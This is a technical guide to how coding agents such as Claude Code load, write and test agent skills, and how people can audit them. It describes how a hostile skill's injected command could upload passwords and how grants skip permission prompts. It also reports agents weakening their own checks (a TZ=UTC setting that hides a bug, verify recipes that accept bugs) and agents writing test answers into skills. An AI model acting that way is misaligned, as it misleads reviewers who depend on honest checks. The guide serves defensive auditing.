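# Agent skills written by coding agents, and how to audit them

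## What an agent skill is and how Claude Code uses one

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes including small programs, that a coding agent opens when it seems relevant to a task. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to finish a task. A program called the harness gives the model tools, loads its skills and enforces permissions, such as by requiring a person's approval before a risky command runs. Claude Code is a harness made by the AI company Anthropic, and skills began there.

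Agents work in sessions, and nothing carries over from one session to the next except what someone saves to a file. An agent may work out by trial and error how to start a project's test database, and a skill saves that knowledge so the next session doesn't have to work it out again. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the post that introduced the format, compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee, and ends with the hope that agents will one day write and revise skills on their own, which they now do. Later sessions follow these self-written skills while producing more code than people can read in full, so one bad line in a skill can affect a lot of software. Skills therefore need audits, in which someone other than the author checks the files and their history and records a decision.

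### The folder and its files

Suppose a team wants its agent to draft release notes the same way every time. A skill for that job could consist of three files:

```text
release-notes/
├── SKILL.md
├── migration.md
└── scripts/
    └── check.sh
```

Only `SKILL.md` is compulsory. Here it is in full:

```markdown
---
name: release-notes
description: Drafts release notes from recent commits. Use when someone asks for a changelog entry or prepares a release.
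allowed-tools: Bash(${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}/scripts/check.sh *)
---

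## Recent commits

!`git log --oneline -30`

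## Instructions

1. Sort the commits above into features, fixes and breaking changes.
2. Add one plain sentence for each to the top of CHANGELOG.md.
3. If a change breaks users' existing code, read migration.md in this folder and follow its template.
4. Run `${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}/scripts/check.sh CHANGELOG.md` and shorten every line it prints.
```

The script, `check.sh`, is two lines long and prints any line of the changelog that runs past 100 characters:

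```sh
#!/bin/sh
awk 'length > 100' "$1"
```

The third file, `migration.md`, holds a template for telling users how to adapt their code.

The settings between the two rows of dashes are the frontmatter, and everything below them is the body. The overview of Agent Skills, the open standard for the format, requires a name and a description in the frontmatter. In Claude Code, every field is optional, according to *Extend Claude with skills*, Anthropic's main documentation page on the subject. If the description is missing, Claude Code uses the first paragraph of the body instead. The body can contain anything, such as the numbered steps in this example or background like a team's naming conventions.

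A skill's location determines who can use it. A skill in a user's personal folder applies to all of that user's projects, while one in a project's `.claude/skills/` folder is included when anyone copies the repository. Organisations can also push skills to all their users, and people can install skills as part of a plugin, which Anthropic describes as a package that bundles skills with other extensions. When two skills share a name, the organisation's version overrides the personal one, and the personal one overrides the project's. All of these override the skills that ship with Claude Code. This matters to an auditor because a project that contains a skill named `code-review` has replaced the built-in code review with its own.

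### How a skill loads

Claude Code loads skills in stages, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. At the start of a session, it puts the name and description of each available skill into the context, the text that the model reads at every step. This takes about 100 tokens per skill, according to Anthropic's developer documentation (a token is a word or a piece of one). At this point, the model has only the name of a release-notes skill and a description of when to use it.

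Claude Code loads the skill's body when the user or the model invokes the skill. The user can type `/release-notes`, and the model can invoke the skill unasked if a request such as "write up what changed since the last version" seems to match the description. Either way, the harness replaces the `git log` command with its output and inserts the whole body into the conversation. Anthropic says the body takes up under 5,000 tokens.

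Other files in the folder take up no space in the agent's context until the agent needs them. If none of the thirty commits breaks anything, the agent has no reason to open `migration.md`. In an example from Anthropic, an agent loads a skill for handling PDF files, finds that the task involves no form-filling, and never reads the file of form-filling instructions. The agent can also run a script without loading its code, so that only the output enters the context.

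In practice, Claude Code does not always follow this design. The documentation labels a bundled script as "executed, not loaded", but in a small test of one script in October 2026, the developer rulestack found that the agent had also read the script in 13 of the 16 runs that executed it (*When a Claude Code skill's reference.md and scripts actually load*). The other three runs matter more for safety, because the agent ran code it had not read.

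Claude Code limits the first stage too, cutting each skill's description at 1,536 characters and limiting the whole list to 1% of the model's context window. When the list is too long, Claude Code keeps the names but drops descriptions, starting with those of the skills the user invokes least. In November 2026, rulestack reported in *Cutting 160 Claude Code skill descriptions to 130 characters* that the list stopped at 30,000 characters even with a model whose window holds a million tokens. After the developer shortened 160 descriptions to fit, one version of Claude Code listed them all, but a slightly later version left one out. So a team with a large library can't assume that the model has seen every skill's description, and a skill that the model can't match to a request will probably go unused.

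An author can also set `disable-model-invocation: true`, which removes the skill's description from the model's context and lets only the user start the skill. Anthropic recommends this for actions with side effects, such as deploying software to customers. If the model tries to invoke such a skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the attempt and tells the model not to carry out the same steps another way.

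Once a skill's body is loaded, it stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. Claude Code does not reread the file on later turns. If someone corrects a faulty skill during a session, the faulty text stays in the conversation, and invoking the skill again adds the corrected version below it.

When a conversation grows too big for the context window, Claude Code replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. It then re-attaches the most recent copy of each invoked skill, starting with the one invoked last, but keeps only the first 5,000 tokens of each and at most 25,000 tokens in total. That is enough for five skills of 5,000 tokens each, so older ones can be dropped entirely. A skill longer than 5,000 tokens loses its ending, including any warning in the last paragraph of its `SKILL.md`. A skill within these limits can also be lost. In *What survives /compact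 in Claude Code*, rulestack found that 2 of 8 compactions dropped the body of an invoked skill, both in sessions resumed through the non-interactive command line.

### What gives a skill power over the machine

Most of a skill is advice, which the model usually follows but can misread or ignore. The user's permission settings still limit what the model can do on the computer. Four features of skills do more than give advice.

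A **tool grant** is the `allowed-tools` setting, which lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user. The example grants permission only to run `check.sh`, with any arguments. The grant expires when the user sends the next message, though the skill's instructions remain in the conversation, and invoking the skill again renews it. The setting only adds permissions, and unlisted tools stay available under the user's ordinary settings, so a short list doesn't mean the skill is limited to those tools. A separate setting, `disallowed-tools`, removes tools until the user's next message. For skills included in a project, the grant takes effect once the user accepts Claude Code's dialog about trusting that folder. Anthropic advises people to review a project's skills before accepting.

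A few characters can change how much a grant allows. One of the documentation's examples, a skill that draws a map of a codebase, comes with the grant `Bash(python3 *)`, which covers the bundled drawing script and any other Python program the agent runs. The grant in the release-notes skill is narrower, but it applies to a file path regardless of what the file contains. If someone rewrites `check.sh`, the agent still has permission to run it.

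An **injected command** is a shell command in the skill file that the harness runs before the model sees the text. In the example it is the line with `git log`, marked by an exclamation mark and backquotes. Claude Code runs the command and replaces the line with the output, so the model sees a list of commits but not the command that fetched them. This puts current facts into the instructions, but the model cannot refuse a dangerous command because it has already run. Claude Code makes a single pass over the file and does not scan the output for further commands, so the output of one command cannot trigger another. The output can still contain untrusted text. In the example, whatever a contributor wrote in a commit message appears right above the instructions. Administrators can switch off injected commands for all skills except those that ship with Claude Code or that the organisation manages.

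**Bundled scripts** are ordinary programs in any language. Anthropic argues that they make skills more reliable. For example, its PDF skill includes a Python script that extracts a form's fields the same way every time. The script uses less compute than a model would, and Claude can run it without loading the script or the PDF into context. Unless it is restricted, a script can do anything the user's account can do. A reader who checks only `SKILL.md` will see the instruction to run the script but not its code.

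The last of the four is the **hook**. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* defines hooks as shell commands that Claude Code runs at specific points in its operation, so that an action always happens whether or not the model would choose it. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists dozens of these points, including the start of a session and the moments before and after a tool runs. Users normally set up hooks themselves, and hooks are a good way to enforce rules such as running the tests, because an agent may not follow a skill's instruction to do so. But a skill's frontmatter can also contain hooks, which apply while the skill is in use. In that case, the skill's author has decided what they run on the user's machine and when. The later section on inspecting a skill before it runs explains how to check all four.

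### What a skill is not

A skill is a file that anyone with access can reuse, copy, compare with an earlier version or delete, whereas a prompt is typed for the task at hand and is gone when the conversation ends. Once loaded, a skill is mostly the same as a prompt, because its body reaches the model as another message in the conversation.

The feature most similar to a skill is `CLAUDE.md`, a file of information about a project that Claude Code loads whether or not the task needs it. Anthropic suggests moving a section of `CLAUDE.md` into a skill once it "has grown into a procedure rather than a fact". The two also differ in how well they persist in long sessions. The project's main `CLAUDE.md` was back in context after each of the eight compactions that rulestack counted. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) compares seven ways of instructing Claude Code, including these two, by when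 each loads, whether it survives compaction and how much authority it carries.

A tool is something the model can call to act, such as a function that edits a file or runs a shell command. A skill describes how to use tools for some purpose. The release-notes skill, for example, would not work in a harness with no tool for running commands. The distinction is slightly less clear for scripts bundled with a skill, since the agent can use them much as it uses tools.

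Finally, a skill changes only what the model reads. It leaves the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, unchanged. If a user deletes the folder and starts a new session, the skill no longer directly influences the model, though any code the model wrote while using it remains. Auditing a skill is feasible because an auditor can read all of it, whereas training changes the weights, and nobody can tell from the weights what a given change did.

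### From a Claude Code feature to a shared standard

Anthropic launched skills in October 2025. Within weeks, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), developers had published thousands of them and written loaders for rival agents such as OpenAI's Codex. On 18 December 2025 Anthropic published the format as an open standard. SiliconANGLE (2025) called this perhaps the most significant part of that day's announcement and linked it to the success of the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's earlier standard for connecting agents to outside tools. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave the standard's name, logo, web domain and code repositories to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then more than 70 agent platforms supported skills, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot,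 and people had published about a million skills. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals, and Jones's *Agent Skills*, the foundation's post about the donation, says a steering committee drawn from several companies will guide it. Security guidance for people who write and install skills was still only an item on the proposed roadmap.

Harnesses that share the skill format can support different features. `allowed-tools` is part of the standard, but injected commands and hooks are Claude Code's additions, so the same skill folder can be more dangerous in one harness than in another.

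### Hostile skills and mistaken skills

Anthropic has warned from the start that a malicious skill may open security holes in the system where it runs or direct the agent to send private data elsewhere. In the release-notes example, an attacker would only need to replace the `git log` line with a command that uploads the user's passwords. The skill could still produce excellent release notes, so testing its output would not reveal the attack. The damage happens the first time the skill runs, so someone has to check it before then. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources or, failing that, to read every file in the folder, paying closest attention to scripts, the outside code they depend on, and any connection to the internet.

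That advice is of little use against the other kind of bad skill, in which an honest author made a mistake. A skill that an agent wrote last week for its own project comes from about as trusted a source as there is. It may contain no suspicious commands, network addresses or excessive permissions and still give bad instructions. Claude Code's designers plan for such mistakes. Its `/verify` skill can save the steps that got an application running so that later sessions can repeat them, and the agent is supposed to edit that record when following it has made a run go wrong.

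The release-notes skill has a mistake of this sort. Its command fetches the last thirty commits, which is enough for a team that releases every week or so. If forty-five commits have piled up since the last release, the oldest fifteen never reach the model, and the notes omit them without warning. The script reports no problem because all the lines are short enough. A security scan would pass the skill, and so would most people reading it quickly. Someone can catch the error by running the skill on a release with more than thirty commits and comparing the notes with the full list.

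## How a coding agent writes a skill for itself

Claude could have written the release-notes skill, including its mistake. Anthropic wants agents to eventually write, edit and evaluate their own skills, and a plugin already helps with that. The reasons for having agents do this work are cost, coverage and fit to the model.

Writing a skill by hand takes the time of someone who knows the procedure and has seen where agents go wrong with it. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't scale as agents move into more specialised work. The paper's system, developed at Alibaba, builds a skill from records of an agent's past runs. This takes about three minutes, not counting the runs themselves.

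Coverage matters because much of the information an agent needs is specific to one project, such as which environment variable the server reads. Nobody outside the project could write this information down, and people inside it rarely do.

A hand-written skill can also help one model and harm another. Ni and colleagues gave Anthropic's own spreadsheet skill to two of Alibaba's Qwen models. On a spreadsheet benchmark, the larger model's score rose from 28% to 48%, while the smaller one's fell from 19% to 10%. The researchers then had each model revise the skill using its own recorded runs. The smaller model gained 20 points from its own revision and 21 from the larger model's. The benefit seems to come from writing with recorded runs available, and it mattered little which model produced them. An agent that writes from its own failures might avoid a poorly suited skill, but the evidence for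 this is weaker than the 20-point gain makes it look.

### Writing a skill on request

In the simplest case, Claude gets something difficult to work, and the user then asks it to save the method as a skill. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to include common mistakes as well as successful approaches. If Claude later goes off track while using the skill, the user can ask it to reflect on what went wrong. This process shows the user what information Claude needs, which is hard to guess in advance.

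Claude writes the file from what is in its context at the time, including the user's requests, the commands it ran and their output. If the user asks at the end of a long session, the skill may therefore be based partly on a compaction summary. The user chooses when to ask and whether the skill goes in a personal or a project folder, and Claude does the rest. The result is an ordinary skill folder, and nothing marks it as agent-written unless someone adds a note.

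The second route, Anthropic's skill-creator plugin, draws on what the user knows. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) recommends it for turning checks that people make by hand into skills. The user installs the plugin, names the job and asks Claude to interview them about how they do it. Claude then drafts the skill from their answers. The plugin can also test the draft, as the next section explains.

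One skill in Anthropic's article checks that every error log includes the ID of the request that failed and never includes the request's contents. Someone has to tell Claude that a team wants this rule. For users who struggle to describe the check they want, Anthropic suggests asking Claude for best practices and editing the answer. The editing matters because Ni and colleagues found that skills drafted from a model's general knowledge alone did little better than no skill.

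### Recording how to start an application

Claude Code's `/run` and `/verify` skills launch the user's application to see whether a change works. By default, Claude infers how to launch it from the project type and files such as the README. Anthropic warns that this becomes unreliable when the project needs a database, an environment file or a multi-step build.

A third skill, `/run-skill-generator`, records how to launch the application so that Claude doesn't have to guess. When the user runs it, Claude gets the application running from a clean environment. It then writes the install commands, environment variables and launch script that worked into a skill in `.claude/skills/run-<name>/` and commits the folder to the repository. Other agents working there then follow the same steps. The user runs the command once per project and again whenever the build changes.

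The clean environment is a useful safeguard because a recipe that relies on something left over on one developer's laptop should fail there. But Claude makes the commit itself, so the recipe can enter the project's history before anyone has read it. If the team reviews pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues read before accepting), that review may be the first time a person sees the file.

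### How `/verify` writes its own check

A bad launch recipe is usually easy to notice because the application doesn't start, but a bad check can pass every time, so the fourth route needs the closest scrutiny.

`/verify` builds and runs the application to confirm that a change does what it should, without relying on tests or type checks. If Claude has no recorded procedure for this, it works one out and writes what worked to `.claude/skills/verify/SKILL.md`. In a repository with several packages, the file goes in the folder of the package Claude was changing. In other projects it goes at the root of the repository, where it replaces the skill of the same name that ships with Claude Code, so the next person to type `/verify` gets the procedure Claude wrote.

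Recording the file also affects when the check runs. The built-in version runs only when a user types the command, though according to Anthropic, Claude could also start it unprompted until version 2.1.215. Since version 2.1.286, if a skill named `verify` exists when a session begins, Claude Code instructs Claude to run it right before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. A recipe recorded at the root triggers this instruction, but the built-in skill doesn't. The instruction disappears if someone has stopped Claude from invoking the skill or turned off Claude Code's built-in guidance on using git.

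In one session, the agent changes some code, works out how to check that the application works, and saves the procedure as a skill. In later sessions, it changes more code, runs the saved procedure and commits. The agent has therefore written the check that its own work must pass. Suppose the skill for an online shop is to start the server, open the home page and confirm that it loads. A later change that charges customers twice at the checkout would pass. "Verified" in a commit message would then mean only that the home page had loaded, and a reviewer would have to open the skill to find that out.

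To avoid merge conflicts, Anthropic lets Claude edit the recorded file only after the file has caused a run to go wrong. Before version 2.1.205, Claude added anything it learned from a run, and the constant edits caused conflicts. With this limit, Claude mostly corrects steps that fail, because a step that is too easy never gives it a reason to make a change.

When a step fails, Claude has to decide whether the recipe is out of date or its new code has broken the application. If it wrongly decides the recipe is out of date, it will rewrite the check to accept the bug. Reviewers should therefore look closely at any commit that changes both the application and `verify/SKILL.md`.

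All of this can happen with an honest agent, and a weak check may still be better than relying on people to remember to run the application before a commit. Members of Anthropic's Claude Code team use a `/verify` skill in their daily work, after separate skills that look for bugs and tidy the code.

A team can keep the convenience and make the check more independent. For bug fixes, Anthropic's course lesson *give claude a feedback loop* recommends having Claude write a test that reproduces the bug and confirm that it fails for the expected reason. The user commits the test before asking for the fix, and a hook stops Claude from editing it, so Claude can't adjust the test to suit its fix. The test can still miss part of the bug, so Anthropic goes a little far in calling a test like this proof that the bug is gone.

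The same approach works for a recorded check. Someone reads the recipe, adds the steps that matter, commits it and sets a deny rule against further edits by Claude. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that deny rules apply in every permission mode. An organisation can also distribute its own skill named `verify`, which takes precedence over one recorded in a project.

### Extracting a skill from many runs

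A skill based on one session reflects whatever happened to go right or wrong that day. Skill extraction uses many sessions instead. It starts from a set of trajectories, each the full record of an agent's steps on one task, and turns them into a single skill. The method in *Trace2Skill* is a clear example. It needs a starting skill, which can be a person's work or a model's rough draft, and a set of tasks with known answers:

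```text
EXTRACT(skill, tasks)
  for each task:
      run the agent with the skill
      save the trajectory and mark it right or wrong
  for each wrong trajectory:
      look for the cause and test a fix
      if the cause is clear, propose an edit to the skill
  for each right trajectory:
      propose an edit that records what worked
  while more than one edit remains:
      divide the edits into small groups
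      merge each group into one edit
  apply the final edit to the skill
```

In the main experiment, Ni and colleagues used 200 spreadsheet tasks. One model did every step, from attempting the tasks to merging the edits, and its weights never changed. It examined failed runs more closely than successful ones. When a run failed, the model could open the files the agent had produced, compare them with the correct answer and try out a fix. It read the record of a successful run once and noted what was worth repeating.

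The model merges the proposed edits in rounds, combining each group of edits into one. With groups of eight, 323 edits would become 41, then 6, then 1. In general, merging *P* edits in groups of *B* takes ⌈log<sub>*B*</sub> *P*⌉ rounds. At each merge, the model removes duplicates, settles conflicts and favours lessons that recur across many separate runs, because these probably reflect the task and not an accident. Ordinary code then applies the result. It rejects changes to files that don't exist, holds back changes that conflict over the same lines and checks the skill's format.

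One run produced 323 edits. The four most common procedures each appeared in between 16% and 55% of the edits, and included recalculating formulas after writing to a spreadsheet and deleting rows in an order that doesn't corrupt the file. Rarer quirks went into separate reference files, which the agent opens only when it needs them.

Instead of producing a merged skill, an agent can revise the skill after every run. In a comparison that used only failed runs, revising took about an hour and merging took three minutes, and each revision depended on the ones before it. The merged skill scored higher on four of the six measures and the step-by-step version on the other two.

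Nobody tests the edits one by one, which is the weak point for an auditor. The system applies the merged result by default, and Ni and colleagues found that some edits fixed one task but broke another. Favouring common lessons could also push a warning about a rare but destructive mistake into a reference file that the agent never opens, or out of the skill altogether.

Still, *Trace2Skill* has an advantage over `/verify` because it uses a benchmark to determine whether each run succeeded. Few software projects have hundreds of tasks with known answers, so an agent extracting skills from everyday work would have to rely on its own opinion of whether it succeeded, or on tests it may have written itself.

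The idea of an agent building its own library dates back at least to *Voyager* (2023), in which an agent playing Minecraft saved the programs that worked and reused them later. Some agents now do this without being asked. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has a built-in process that reviews its work and writes skills in the background, so the user may do nothing except notice that a new skill has appeared.

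### From a debugging session to a committed skill

Suppose a developer asks Claude to fix a bug in an online shop's discount codes. Claude changes the code, but the tests can't reach their database, so it starts one. The tests then complain of missing tables, and Claude creates them. Now the discount tests pass, but two tests of delivery dates fail. Claude discovers that they pass when it sets the time zone to UTC, takes this for a quirk of the test setup and moves on. With everything passing, the developer asks Claude to save how it got the tests running, and it writes this file:

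```markdown
---
name: test-shop
description: Starts the test database and runs the shop's tests. Use before running or debugging tests.
---

1. Start the database with `docker compose up -d --wait test-db`.
2. Create the tables with `npm run migrate:test`.
3. Run the tests with `TZ=UTC npm test`.
```

The mistake is `TZ=UTC`. The two tests failed because the shop really does show the wrong delivery date to customers in some time zones. Claude has saved a way of hiding that bug, and every session that follows the skill will hide it again. A person had several chances to notice:

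| Moment | What a person could have looked at | Why they might miss it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The tests start to pass | The terminal, where two date tests fail and then pass under `TZ=UTC` | The developer is waiting for the final result |
| The developer asks for a skill | Claude's account of the failures it worked around | The developer doesn't ask for one |
| Claude writes the file | The text of the skill, in a permission prompt | The prompt may never appear |
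| Someone commits the file | The new lines in the diff | The discount fix takes up most of the diff |
| A colleague reviews the pull request | The skill alongside the fix | Setting a time zone for tests looks routine |
| A later session uses the skill | The test command that Claude runs | All the tests pass |

Whether the permission prompt appears depends on Claude Code's permission mode. A project's skills are stored in `.claude`, which Anthropic treats as a protected folder, so users can't approve writes to it in advance through their settings files. In Manual mode, and in the mode that accepts ordinary file edits automatically, Claude Code asks the user each time, unless the user chooses the option to approve all further writes to `.claude` for the rest of the session. In bypass mode, Claude writes the file without asking.

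In auto mode, a second model called the classifier decides instead of the user. Auto mode is now the usual starting mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that it caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests. But nothing in `test-shop` is dangerous, so a safety check has little to catch. The classifier also can't see command output, a restriction that protects it from hostile text in files and web pages. It could see that Claude had run the tests again with `TZ=UTC`, but not that two tests had failed without that setting.

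The second of these chances takes the least effort. Before accepting a skill, the developer can ask Claude to list every failure it encountered in the session and what made each one go away.

### Skills that take effect before anyone reviews them

Claude may have been using `test-shop` for hours by the time a colleague opens the pull request, because Claude Code monitors skill folders and picks up new, edited or deleted skills during the session. A new skill is available as soon as Claude has written it, unless the project had no `.claude/skills/` folder when the session started, in which case the user has to run `/reload-skills` first. An edit to a skill that is already in the conversation takes effect the next time the skill is invoked.

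A tool grant in the new file can take effect just as early. According to Anthropic's August 2026 documentation, a project's grants took effect only after the user accepted the trust dialog. According to the November version, Claude Code applies them even in a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never trusted.

Skills in a user's personal folder may never be reviewed, since they don't belong to any project's repository. Claude Code watches that folder too, so a mistake Claude saves there while working on one project can reach an open session in another.

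Claude can also write mods, which are small programs that change how Claude Code behaves. Some are stored in `.claude/skills/` too. Anthropic announced in its changelog for 9 November 2026 that, in auto and bypass modes, mods Claude writes during a session now turn on without asking the user. A mod's tool calls no longer raise permission prompts either, though deny rules and an organisation's policies still apply.

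Pull request review works less well for skills than for ordinary code. It usually stops faulty code before it reaches users. But by the time a reviewer rejects a faulty skill, code that Claude wrote while following it may already be in other commits, and someone has to go back and check them.

A team can avoid some of this by asking Claude to write new skills in a folder that Claude Code doesn't load from, such as `skill-drafts/`, and having a person read each one before moving it into `.claude/skills/`. This works for skills written on request, but `/run-skill-generator` and `/verify` choose their own locations, so someone should read what they have written before starting the next session.

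## Testing whether a self-written skill helps

Someone who read `test-shop` would probably approve it, and the tests pass in every session that follows it. To find out whether a skill like this helps, someone has to give an agent the same tasks with and without it and compare the results, because an agent that does well with the skill might have done just as well without it.

Researchers have made this comparison thousands of times. Their results for self-written skills range from clear harm to clear benefit, mostly because their experimental setups differ.

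### Running the comparison

To test the release-notes skill, a tester would first collect real requests from the team, in their original wording, such as "write up what changed since the last version". At least one should be hard in a way the skill's author may not have considered, like the release with forty-five commits. The tester also needs a way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, which could be a list of every change since the last release.

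Each request then goes to two new sessions, one with the skill and one without. The sessions need to be new because an old one may already contain the skill's text, and the session in which Claude wrote the skill also contains everything Claude learned while working. The files need to be reset too. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, restored the project folder before every run. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, also deleted any other skills in the repository, so that only the skill under test could affect the result.

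The tester can run a session without the skill by moving its folder out of `.claude/skills/`. If the skill is a `verify` recipe at the root of the repository, moving it restores the built-in `/verify`. The tester then compares Claude's recorded check with Anthropic's, which the team would otherwise use.

A test should check separately whether the agent invokes the skill and whether its output is right. Anthropic suggests trying a new skill both by typing its name and by asking for something that matches its description. If only the typed command works, the description needs changing. If the agent invokes the skill and still leaves out fifteen commits, the problem is in the body. If the notes are right but the agent never opened the skill, they aren't evidence that the skill helped. The tester should also try a few requests that the skill isn't meant for, such as "who changed the login page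 last week?", and check that the agent doesn't invoke it.

An agent's results vary from run to run, so each request needs several runs. Suppose an agent passes a task in two of five runs without a skill and in four of five with it. Even if the skill made no difference, at least four of the six passes would fall by chance in the runs with the skill about a quarter of the time.

Adding tasks usually helps more than adding runs. Han and colleagues gave each skill ten tasks and calculated how much the skill changed the score on each. If a skill has no effect, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 equally likely ways to assign the signs. The p-value is the share of these that put the average at least as far from zero as the observed average. With five tasks there are only 32 ways, so even a skill that helps on all five gets a p-value of 2/32,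 or about 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A team with five tasks can't get a statistically significant result from this test, but it can still learn a lot by reading the outputs.

Some qualities, such as whether release notes are clear, need a judge. The judge can be a person or a model, but shouldn't know which version of the skill produced which output. Someone who has just revised the skill, for example, will want the new version to win.

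Anthropic's skill-creator automates much of this. It keeps the tests in a file called `evals/evals.json`, which for the release-notes skill might begin like this:

```json
{
  "skill_name": "release-notes",
  "evals": [
    {
      "id": 1,
      "prompt": "Write up what changed since version 2.3.",
      "expected_output": "A sentence for each of the 45 commits since 2.3",
      "files": []
    }
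  ]
}
```

The plugin runs each prompt with and without the skill, grades the outputs against specific checks, and records each run's time and token use. It can also have a model compare two versions blind, and it can test separately whether the description triggers the skill when it should.

### When the skill's author also writes the tests

It is convenient to have Claude draft both the skill and its tests, but a mistake in one will often appear in the other. The obvious test for `test-shop` is whether the shop's tests pass, but they pass because of `TZ=UTC`. An author who thought thirty commits were enough for any release is unlikely to write a test with forty-five.

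Tests based on a skill's text can also reward an agent just for obeying the skill. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) comes from Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills. It describes a system that generates tasks and hidden scoring criteria from a skill, then has an agent attempt each task with and without the skill. One set of criteria covers whether the agent finished the job, and another covers whether it followed the skill's conventions. For a skill about Hugging Face's command-line tool, the second set gives points for checking the user's identity with exactly `hf auth whoami`.

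A higher score on the second set means the skill changed what the agent did, though not necessarily for the better. For example, criteria drawn from `test-shop` would award points for setting `TZ=UTC`. Shaposhnikov and colleagues combine the two scores into one, so anyone using a system like this should look at each score separately.

It is safer to take tests from work people have already checked, such as the last few releases and their final notes. Whoever prepares the tests should keep them from the agent that writes the skill, because an agent that can see how its work will be graded may put the answers in the skill. This has happened.

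### Skills written before any attempt at the task

It happened in the best-known experiment on self-written skills. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, assembled 87 tasks in eight fields, including software engineering, finance and natural science. Each task comes with curated skills and a program that checks the result. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. With three of these combinations, the researchers also tested skills that the agents wrote themselves:

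| Agent | No skill | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Compared with having no skill, the self-written skills lowered the agents' scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while the curated ones raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

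Each test of a self-written skill used two sessions. In the first, an agent received the task, its files and skill-creator, and was told to write skills for that type of task but not to solve the task itself. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills. Claude Code ran both sessions in the same sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and wrote new skills for every trial. Codex and Gemini CLI wrote their skills once per task and reused them.

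So the agents wrote down procedures they had never carried out. Their skills were more like the ones Ni and colleagues' models drafted from general knowledge than like a method saved after a successful session.

Li and colleagues read some of the trajectories and found four causes. The most common was that the second agent never opened the skills. Of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI trajectories they read, 10 contained no sign that the agent knew the skills existed.

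In Claude Code, writing the skill could also replace doing the task. One task was to convert a 3D model to a different file format. The first agent produced a correct file while working out its method, but put it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. It was still saving the skill when the trial ended.

Some skills were wrong. In one task, which involved calculating the mass of a scanned object, the agent's skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and included a script to convert them. In both trials the second agent ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, though it did everything else correctly. The curated skill warned against assuming millimetres.

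The last cause explains the self-written skills' clearest success. The task was to stop parts of a web page from shifting as it loads. Claude Code passed every time with its own skill and failed every time with the curated one. But the agent that wrote the skill had worked in the same sandbox that the checking program would later inspect. The skill listed the components at fault and every identifier the checker looked for, and it gave an order for the fixes. It was effectively an answer key, but a tester who looked only at the score would have rated it excellent.

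This audit's findings call for caution because it covered only twelve trajectories, which the researchers chose for their extreme gaps between conditions. The most common cause it found was that agents didn't open the skill. An unopened skill should leave an agent's score about the same, so this can explain why the skills didn't help Codex and Gemini CLI, but not why their scores fell by 11 points. The released records leave out the sessions in which those two agents wrote their skills, which makes the drop hard to explain.

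In the units example, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checker ten days after the runs to accept the millimetre answer as well. Both readings of the file may have been reasonable. If so, the skill's fault was that it presented a guess as a fact, so the next agent didn't check.

Claude Code also ran at a higher effort setting with its own skills than without any, which should, if anything, have improved the results with self-written skills. Each self-written condition is missing a few trials, at most 8 of 261, too few to reverse the result.

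The test favored the curated skills. The researchers chose them from the top quarter of skills by quality and rejected tasks that were no easier with a skill, so a typical skill will probably help less on a typical task.

### Skills written from experience

Agents do better when they write skills after doing the work. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, tested this in five domains: household tasks in a simulated home, spreadsheets, software engineering, web search and calling software tools. They split the tasks in each domain in half. A model attempted the first half, another model (or the same one) turned the trajectories into a single skill, and the first model then attempted the second half with that skill. The researchers define the gain from a skill as

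Δ(*E*, *M*, *D*) = Perf(*M* | *S*, *Q*) − Perf(*M* | *Q*)

Here *M* is the model doing the tasks, *E* is the model that writes the skill, and *D* is the domain. *S* is the skill *E* wrote from *M*'s trajectories, *Q* is the second half of the tasks, and Perf is the average score. A gain below zero is called negative transfer, and means the agent scores lower with the skill than without it.

Six models did tasks in five domains using skills written by each of five models, which made 150 pairings. The skill helped in 75% of them and harmed in 25%. Harm was most common in the simulated home, at 47% of pairings, and least common in spreadsheets and software engineering, at 13% each. But a pairing counts as helped however small the gain, and one gained only 0.14 points. In software engineering, no model's average gain reached 3 points.

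The main experiment put the skill in the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before a task, so the model didn't have to find it. It also used simple programs instead of a full harness. In a smaller test on spreadsheets with Claude Code and Codex, the average gain was only 0.4 points. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored higher with each of the three skills tested. With Opus 4.6, it scored one point higher with each of two skills and 3.5 points lower with the third.

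The strongest model did not write the best skills for spreadsheet tasks. GPT-5.4 scored highest without a skill, but the skills it wrote helped models, including itself, the least on average. The best skills came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Skills based only on failed runs did worse than those based on other mixes of trajectories, which is a reason to be wary of a skill that Claude writes after a session in which nothing worked.

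### Judging a skill by its text

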